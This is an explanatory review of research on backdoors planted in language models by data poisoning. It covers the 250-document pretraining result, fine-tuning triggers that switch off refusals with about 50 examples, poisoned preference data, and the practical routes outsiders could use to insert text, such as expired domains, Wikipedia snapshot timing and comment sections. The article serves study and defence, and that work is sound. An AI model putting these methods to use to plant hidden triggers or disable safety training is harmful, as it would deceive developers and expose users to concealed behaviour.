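# How few training examples can plant a backdoor in a language model, and what this shows about what models learn

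## What a backdoor is and what it is taken to show

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The usual way to plant one is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the wanted behaviour, and the model learns the link along with everything else in the data. The word comes from software security. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares these backdoors to conventional ones, in which hidden code gives extra privileges to anyone who enters, say, a secret password, while the program works normally for everyone else.

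Backdoors are a security problem because a developer who tests a model on ordinary prompts will find nothing wrong with it. They are also useful for studying how models learn, because the experimenter knows exactly which examples were added to the training data, can change their number or content, and can measure the effect on the model's behavior.

### How outside text reaches a model

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as large in quantity and low in quality. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

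Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect a much smaller set of prompts with good answers and train the model on them, again by next-token prediction. In preference training, people compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training.

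Strangers' text can enter at several of these points. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may be writing training data. Anthropic still used public internet text to train Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, along with public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. Developers use less data in post-training and choose it more carefully, but much of it still comes from outside. According to NIST, instruction data and preference comparisons may come from large numbers of people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists feedback that users submit and data that they allow the company to use.

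### Measuring a backdoor

A harmless backdoor might make a model that normally answers English questions in English answer in German whenever the prompt contains the phrase "copper lantern". The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to German is the target behaviour. A poisoned example is a training text in which the phrase appears and German follows; all other training texts are clean. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a switch of this kind and measured it in three ways, which the invented prompts below illustrate.

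| Prompt | What a precise backdoor produces | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How do bees make honey? | English | Clean accuracy |
| Copper lantern. How do bees make honey? | German | Attack success rate |
| Copper lantana. How do bees make honey? | English | Near-trigger accuracy |

Attack success rate is the percentage of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. Chen and colleagues write it as the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the trained model, x is an input carrying the trigger and y is the output the attacker wants. A high rate alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. If the target behaviour is answering in German, a model that answers every prompt in German scores 100% without having one. High clean accuracy, the percentage of untriggered prompts on which the model behaves normally, rules out this case.

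Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A low value means the model has learned something broader than the trigger, perhaps "any odd phrase at the start". A high value can result partly from training that teaches the model to tell the trigger from similar phrases. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) also trained some models on decoys, which share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers.

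The count is the number of poisoned examples, and the share is their percentage of the training data. A hundred poisoned examples are a 1% share of 10,000 training examples but only a 0.01% share of a million.

### From stop signs to instruction data

Early poisoning attacks were mostly meant to lower a system's overall accuracy, which its owner could notice. In 2017 two groups showed that a neural network could keep its accuracy and still carry a hidden fault. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. To the training data they added copies of images with a small mark and a label of their choosing. On handwritten digits, the network gave marked images the planted label more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. They then built a road-sign detector that misread more than 90%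 of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office.

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add a few images. In a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, five poisoned images were enough to make the system mistake inputs resembling one chosen picture for a chosen person. About 50 were enough to make a general trigger, such as a pair of glasses that anyone could put on, work more than 90% of the time. A different pair of glasses had no effect. Fifty images are about 0.008% of the training set, so backdoors that needed only a very small share of the data were documented from the start, at least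 for images.

A defender can search a text dataset for a suspicious phrase, so Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested whether poisoned examples have to contain the trigger. They fine-tuned a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,439 training examples, and tried to make it label any sentence containing a certain James Bond title as positive. With 50 poisoned examples that included the title, the attack succeeded every time. With 50 that shared no token with the title, it succeeded 49% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A model can therefore learn a response to a phrase from poisoned examples that never mention it. Stray text would not do this by accident, because the researchers used an automated search to find wording whose effect on the model would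 resemble that of the missing title.

These classifiers each did a single task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models that follow written instructions across many tasks. They fine-tuned T5, a family of language models from Google, on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each, five of which contained poisoned examples. They wanted the phrase "James Bond" to push the model towards the favourable answer on any task. To test this, they inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the three-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of these texts.

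That figure comes from examples with false labels, such as a hostile sentence marked as positive. When every poisoned example had a correct label, so that a human reviewer would have found no wrong ones, 100 examples produced 55.6% and 400 produced 77.6%.

The figure of 100 examples is easy to overinterpret because several other things mattered as much. The model originally went through its data ten times, and when Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes, the rate was 21.4% with the same 100 examples. In a second experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared, always using 756 poisoned examples. These cut scores on new tasks by more than 40 points when they were spread over 36 training tasks, but when they were concentrated in two, they did barely more damage than inserting the phrase into the prompts of an unpoisoned model. Larger models were easier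 to poison in the first experiment, but the largest was the most resistant in the second.

### Count, share and dilution

For years researchers described the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. Gu and colleagues observed that work on poisoned training sets typically assumed the attacker could influence a fixed proportion of the data, and Chen and colleagues gave 20% as an example. Souly and colleagues cite earlier pretraining experiments that poisoned 0.1% of the data.

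The habit rests on the assumption that clean data dilutes poisoned data, so that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training set. If so, the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the training set, and large models become hard to attack because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, a share of 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. Some attackers might manage even the larger number. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that a determined attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public pretraining dataset.

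There is some basis for the assumption. Clean and poisoned examples train the same parameters, so long stretches of clean training could plausibly erase a planted link. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a related formal limit. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a given case right, then with N training examples in total, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The tolerable number therefore rises with N. However, this limit applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training with no defence may fail with far fewer poisoned examples.

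However, a clean example without the trigger contains no evidence about what should follow the trigger. A million ordinary English answers would not contradict the rule that "copper lantern" calls for a German answer. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution by clean data.

Most early experiments could not show which of these views was right. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), for example, varies the poisoned share from 1% to 10% but keeps the total number of examples constant, so the number of poisoned examples rises with the share. Separating the two requires keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports cases where adding clean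 data strengthens the planted behaviour.

### Two senses of representing intent

If a hundred examples are enough to plant a backdoor, we can't tell from that number alone what the model learned. It may have learned quickly because there was so little to learn, only a link from some words to an output. Or pretraining may have already supplied a rich concept, such as "a text meant to mislead", and the examples only attached a trigger to it.

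The first possibility is that the model has learned a surface association, a link from a pattern of text to an output. Such a link does not depend on anyone's purpose, even when the pattern is quite abstract. For example, a model might learn to switch to German at any mention of a river, and not just when it sees a particular string of letters.

The alternative is often described as the model "representing intent", a phrase with two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, the model tracks the purpose behind a text, meaning that some internal state differs according to why a person wrote or asked for something, and that difference changes the output. In the second, the model has a purpose of its own, a state that steers its outputs towards some end across varied situations. A model could do the first without the second. For example, it might detect that a request comes from a swindler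 and respond accordingly while having no purpose of its own. Explanations of particular backdoors range from simple associations between words to a change of persona, a set of traits that appears across unrelated prompts.

The results of Wan and colleagues somewhat favour surface association. They chose their poisoned examples by treating the language model as a much simpler one that only counts words and short phrases. This worked, which they took as a sign that such simple models can approximate large ones. The method's success is weaker evidence about what the trained model contains, because a simple model can pick examples that work on a complex one. The backdoor also spread to new tasks, which rules out the simplest link, from "James Bond" to the word "positive", since a favourable verdict takes a different form in a test for threats than in a film review. The backdoor probably involved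 some general notion of a favourable judgement, but it need not have involved anyone's purpose.

Two kinds of experiment could do better. The first keeps the questions and answers the same but changes the purpose the answers serve. Experimenters would train two copies of a model on the same English questions with the same German answers. In the first copy's training data, the users mention that they are practising German. In the second's, they mention that they read only English, so the German answers withhold the information they asked for. If the second copy later becomes obstructive on prompts where language plays no part, the German text cannot be the explanation, because both copies trained on it. However, the purpose still has to be conveyed in words, and the model may learn to respond to those words instead. Experimenters can reduce this problem by stating the same purpose in many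 ways and leaving all of those statements out of the test prompts.

The other kind of test keeps the rule and changes the wording. For example, researchers could train a model to switch to German when a prompt mentions the Rhine or the Loire, then test it on the Mekong. If it switches, it has learned an abstract condition, but this is still compatible with a surface association between that condition and German. To test whether the model has a purpose of its own, the rule has to be a goal, and the test has to change the means of reaching it. A model that answers in German to keep readers from understanding should pick another language for a reader who knows German, while a model that only links a phrase to German will still answer in German.

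Behaviour can only support an inference about internal states, so the strongest test is to find a candidate state, alter it and see how the output changes. Gu and colleagues did an early version of this with their road-sign detector, amplifying groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. After retraining on Swedish signs, the network's accuracy on stickered signs was 61.6% without the amplification and 30.8% at its strongest setting. Accuracy on clean signs fell much less, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so those neurons carried information about whether a sticker was present. To establish that a model represents intent, an experimenter would need the same kind of evidence for a state that changes with the purpose of a text when the wording stays the same.

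## 250 documents in pretraining, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Testing whether clean data dilutes a backdoor planted in pretraining requires training a complete model for every measurement. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models and published the results in October 2025. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, which made eight pairings of model and dataset. Three document counts per pairing gave 24 settings, and they ran each with three random seeds.

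Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic says an attacker could, for example, put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable whenever they retrieve its text. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could test for it at any point during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after further training. For instance, a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text much like any other, so researchers can't test whether a trigger switches off its refusals until it has been trained to refuse.

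### Perplexity and the main result

The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probability pₜ to the t-th of T tokens, given all the tokens before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ).

If a model picked each token from 50 equally likely candidates, the perplexity of its text would be 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably degraded beyond that point.

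No model reached that mark with 100 poisoned documents, but all of them did with 250. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest, or 1.6 tokens in every million. The perplexity figures below are approximate because they were read from Anthropic's chart of the runs with 250 documents.

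| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Average distance between poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens | 400–500 |

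The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned text but responded latest and least, the opposite of what we would expect if clean text diluted the poison. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly vanished, and perplexity had risen by 355 to 460 in all four models by the end of training. Even these outputs were much less random than the poisoned documents. A model choosing evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000.

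In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity stayed low until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then rose steeply. The 600-million-parameter model needed 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents therefore seem to have failed because they ended just before perplexity would have risen. The runs with 500 documents reached the rise after about half as much training, and so about half as much clean text, as those with 250, but after nearly the same number of poisoned documents.

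The larger models' faster learning could still have hidden some dilution. The two smaller models were also trained on half and double the data, which varied the amount of clean text fourfold while model size stayed the same. Perplexity rose sharply after about the same number of poisoned documents in each case, which is good evidence against strong dilution in those models. For the two larger models, size and data grew together, so we can't tell whether a 13-billion-parameter model would have needed fewer documents if it had trained on less clean text. This matters little to an attacker, since developers normally increase both together.

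For the gibberish models, the researchers compared only prompts with the trigger and prompts without it, so we don't know whether a similar but wrong trigger would also have produced gibberish.

### Switching to German

Gibberish is a crude behaviour to plant, because the trigger only has to disrupt the model's predictions. Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test whether the pattern would hold for a behaviour that leaves the text fluent. In these, the trigger was an invented three-word phrase that made a model continue an English text in German. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model from its halfway point instead of training one from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from many points in training.

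One group of runs lasted 300 steps, each of which updated the model once on a batch of 1,024 text sequences. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples. Runs with very different shares had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples, even though a run at the lowest share needed fifty times as much text to reach that number as a run at the highest. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high, so these models had learned to respond to the particular phrase.

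Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poisoned examples, and found that denser batches required more of these examples in total to reach the same success rate. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A batch with 500 poisoned examples produces only one update, so most of those examples add little. In a realistic attack, the poisoned examples would be thinly scattered, so this inefficiency would hardly arise.

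In the most extreme form of packing, the researchers trained on batches that contained only poisoned examples. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate. That is only four updates but about 4,000 examples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish runs, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to every set-up. Four batches also sufficed whether training started from a snapshot taken after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 steps in Pythia's original training. All the clean data came before the poisoned data and so could not have erased the backdoor, which makes this test limited evidence against dilution. It mainly shows that a nearly finished model is no harder to poison than one earlier in training.

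An appendix fits a formula to the Pythia results:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β is the amount of poisoned data, apparently counted in fully poisoned batches. It gives 0.5% at β = 0, 48% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 4, and the size of the dataset does not appear in it. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it is best read as a summary of the curve.

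The fully poisoned batches also lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. When training continued on clean text, that accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. For a while, clean data therefore helped an attacker by removing the stray switches to German that might have revealed the backdoor. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed it either. After five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, one model scored within about one percentage point of the original model on each of eight tests of reading, science and reasoning.

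### Clean training and corrective examples

To see how long the backdoor would last, the researchers first trained models until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but there was no simple pattern. The backdoor that weakened fastest at first was later stronger than one that had initially faded more slowly. The gibberish runs included poisoned documents until the end of training, so those models never had a long period of training on clean text alone.

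People who cite the 250-document result often add a more encouraging one, that 50 to 100 good examples weaken the backdoor and about 2,000 nearly remove it. Both numbers come from an appendix, and neither was measured on the gibberish models. The first is from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model into which Souly and colleagues had fine-tuned the German switch with 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. They then fine-tuned it further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. The second is from the poisoned Pythia model, where 2,000 examples of the same kind brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training.

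These corrections worked without anyone having to find the trigger, but whoever wrote the examples had to know that unwanted German was the problem. The researchers note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small number of weights, which may have made the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo unusually easy to overwrite. They call the exercise simulated alignment and say they did not assess whether pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

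### How far the result extends

Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. It added that earlier work had found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or to switch off its safety guardrails than to make it produce gibberish. Nolan (2025) went further in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter, introducing the study as showing that a few hundred documents can poison "even the biggest AI models".

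The experiments' datasets range from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 10 trillion tokens, 38 times the largest dataset tested. A flat trend over the first range is some reason to expect a flat trend over the second, but this extrapolates across nearly as large a factor as the data cover. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the largest model was much smaller than those at the frontier and that producing gibberish is very different from secretly copying out a user's data.

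As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gibberish runs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closest in method, with three models of up to 4 billion parameters pretrained on poisoned web text. All three trained on the same 96 billion tokens, so comparing them does not test what happens when the data grows with the model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial check of whether the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share. The researchers pretrained five models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing a little added material that favoured one company over a rival. There was no trigger, so this was not a backdoor, and they fixed the share of poisoned text, not the amount. But some models happened to train on similar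 amounts at very different shares. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a share of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at 0.001%. Preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. With ten times as much poisoned text, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs match less well. Preference rose by 16.0 points in a 150-million-parameter model trained on about 600,000 poisoned tokens, but by only 11.2 in the largest model, which trained on 520,000. Overall, the amount of poisoned text predicts the effect better than its share does, but these are small models and each score rests on only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

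Follow-up work on fine-tuning supports the general finding more than the specific figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, with a more complicated target behaviour. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and not their share, but nothing worked with fewer than 750. *Homeopathic Learning* found that with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one of them, but with 1,500 the effect persisted at every amount of clean data tested. In the gibberish runs, poisoned documents must have been far rarer than one per batch, yet the backdoor still formed, so a low density does not always prevent a backdoor.

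### Could an outsider place 250 documents?

Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage attackers, but argued that their main obstacle is getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset, not the number of documents needed. It said an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. The experiments don't test this last claim, because all the poisoned documents were of broadly similar length. We can't tell whether one document of 420,000 tokens would have the same effect as 250 shorter ones, and the Pythia results on dense batches give some reason to doubt it. Anthropic also argued that defenders have the advantage of moving second, since they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

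*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of access to training data, examined two weaknesses. The first affects datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, mostly of images, which each user downloads separately. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys those domains controls what later users download from them. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets, which is about 40,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million.

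The second weakness concerns Wikipedia, which many developers include in their pretraining data through periodic snapshots. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a malicious edit so that the snapshot includes it, even if volunteers undo it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues analyzed this method and produced the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia, along with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They expected rate limits and bans to keep any real attack well below those levels, but 250 articles would be only about 0.004% of the more than six million in English Wikipedia.

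These were estimates and simulations, and the researchers altered no live page. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method against two of the datasets and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed. However, hash checks also reject images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking the snapshots in random order or delaying each one to allow time for trusted editors' corrections. A delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the proportion of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

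Neither remedy helps much with the wider web, where there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Much pretraining text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues asked how often text posted in a public comment section would reach a finished training dataset. They broke the question into three steps and multiplied the results:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had a comment section.
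- 71.9% of comments survived the software that extracts plain text from a page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider achievable with automated posting. They also examined online advertising, which failed completely because the text of the adverts never reaches the crawled page.

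The estimate could be too high or too low. Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and on pages that do have one, about 4% of comments would get through. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accept posts from people without an account, and the calculation leaves out spam filters and moderators. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of websites, and they modelled only one developer's filters.

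Combining their 0.13% with the 250 documents is also a problem because their comments were much shorter than those documents. The comments were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 pages with one comment each would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 gibberish documents. Gibberish is also the text that data preparation is most likely to destroy. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, random characters planted after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims favouring one company over another survived in 65.3%. An outsider would therefore have a better chance of placing fluent text, but Souly and colleagues established the figure of 250 only for gibberish.

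## Fine-tuning examples that switch off refusals

Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that removes refusals by moving from pretraining to fine-tuning, where the starting model already refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter assistant model from Meta, to keep refusing these requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Most of the training data was harmless instructions with helpful answers. Each poisoned example was a harmful question with the trigger and a harmful answer. For each of these, the researchers also included a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. They tested the model on new questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether it had complied.

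The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers summarised the results in a fitted formula:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. It gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
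| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest, yet they work about equally well in both. In the formula, a larger dataset weakens the attack only slightly. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, its logarithm rises by a factor of 5/3, so 0.86^β has to fall by the same factor to keep the success rate constant. This takes between three and four extra poisoned examples, since ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4.

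The top of the range is less exact, because the formula can't exceed 86% and at least one model did. That model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so it had learned the phrase fairly precisely. Ordinary capability tests would not have singled it out. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 75% after fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored only 50%.

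All the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show how well 50 poisoned examples would work alongside 5,000 refusals. The matching refusals also help the attacker, because they leave the trigger as the only consistent difference between harmful questions that get an answer and those that don't. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a direct link from trigger to answer as the easiest thing for a model to learn from such data.

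The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but again the amount of clean data made little difference. They couldn't determine why it needed more, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the service. One possible factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. When they planted the backdoor that makes the model switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But with 1,000 examples, raising only the learning rate, from the lowest setting to the highest, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The number is therefore nearly constant only while the training settings stay the same.

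The order of the examples matters too. In the runs above, the researchers shuffled poisoned and clean examples together. When they put the poisoned examples and matching refusals first, the harmless examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them cut the success rate to near zero. With the poisoned examples last, 100 worked well but 20 did not, and the model needed fewer poisoned examples if it had first trained on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. The researchers had no good explanation for this. Clean data hardly matters when mixed in with the poisoned examples, but a separate block of it can weaken a backdoor or make one harder to plant.

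### Poisoned preference data

Earlier work on preference training had suggested that attackers need far more poisoned data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on it.

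Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. Its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 43% when the trigger was present, but stayed at about 74% without it. The backdoor appeared in the final language model only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned.

Poisoned comparisons reach the language model only through the reward model, which could weaken their effect in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a poisoned example contains the harmful answer, and training raises the probability of every token in it. A poisoned comparison only changes the reward model's scores, so in reinforcement learning the language model has to write a harmful answer itself before a high score can reinforce it. A model that already tends to answer safely will rarely do so. At 0.5% poisoning, the scores are also unreliable,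 since the reward model still ranked the safer answer higher in 43% of triggered pairs. Training also penalizes the language model for moving far from the starting model. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so preference training already has to tolerate wrong labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) partly tests this explanation, because it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on DPO with the same dataset still needed to poison 4% to 5% of the comparisons when these were chosen at random. The researchers reduced this to 0.5% by first training a model on clean data and using it to select the most influential comparisons, which an ordinary annotator could hardly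 do.

So the reward model can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons may be a weak way to teach a model what to write. DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, but that gap can widen while the preferred answer stays unlikely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for an experiment with 10% poisoned comparisons. The models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in nearly all the training pairs, but on new prompts they produced such answers only to a limited extent.

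Rando and Tramèr never changed the size of the dataset, so the threshold could equally be a share of poisoned comparisons or a fixed number, about 2,100, in a dataset of any size. They inferred that the share matters more than the number, because two passes through data with a 3% share worked less well than one pass with 5%. But the second pass repeated the same comparisons and added no new ones.

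One of Rando and Tramèr's results does conflict with the Llama experiments. Supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data, without reinforcement learning, produced no backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. This may be because Souly and colleagues began with a model already trained as an assistant and used an automatic grader to confirm that each poisoned answer complied, while Rando and Tramèr began with models that had only been pretrained and relied on answers already in the dataset.

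Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes newer models fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples meant to make them call an "oracle" instead of answering directly. When reinforcement learning followed, 9 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 30 were enough in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In a version of the Qwen experiment without a trigger, responses that called the oracle earned higher rewards than the others, so reinforcement learning made a rare behaviour common. Reinforcement learning therefore protects a model only if the planted behaviour is too rare to be rewarded or earns too little reward when it appears. These backdoors did not remove refusals, so the numbers of examples are not directly comparable with the 50 used for Llama.

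### Agreement without harmful content

The poisoned examples in the Llama experiments contained harmful answers, so the model might have learned from them what to write as well as when to write it. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead used poisoned examples in which a harmful request with a one-word trigger was answered only with "Sure". As in the Llama experiments, they added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal. They mixed everything into datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

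As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the proportion of triggered answers that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100% in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Beyond about 50 examples, the triggered models went on to write harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model wrote harmful content in fewer than 15% of cases. The test requests were all new, and the models had refused every one before fine-tuning. Model size and dataset size made little difference to the threshold.

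GPT-3.5-turbo crossed the same threshold at about 50 examples, but it wrote "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training separates agreeing to a request from supplying the content. However, the examples taught the models to write "Sure" and stop, so the Llama models' behaviour needs explaining, not GPT-3.5-turbo's. The two fine-tuning set-ups may differ in whether they train the model on the marker that ends an answer. A model that never learned to stop after "Sure" would continue with whatever text was most likely to follow.

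In another experiment, the poisoned requests were harmless too. The models then needed about 150 examples to agree reliably, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate stayed near zero. Agreement had spread from harmless requests to harmful ones, and Llama sometimes went on to give a harmful answer, although no training example contained one.

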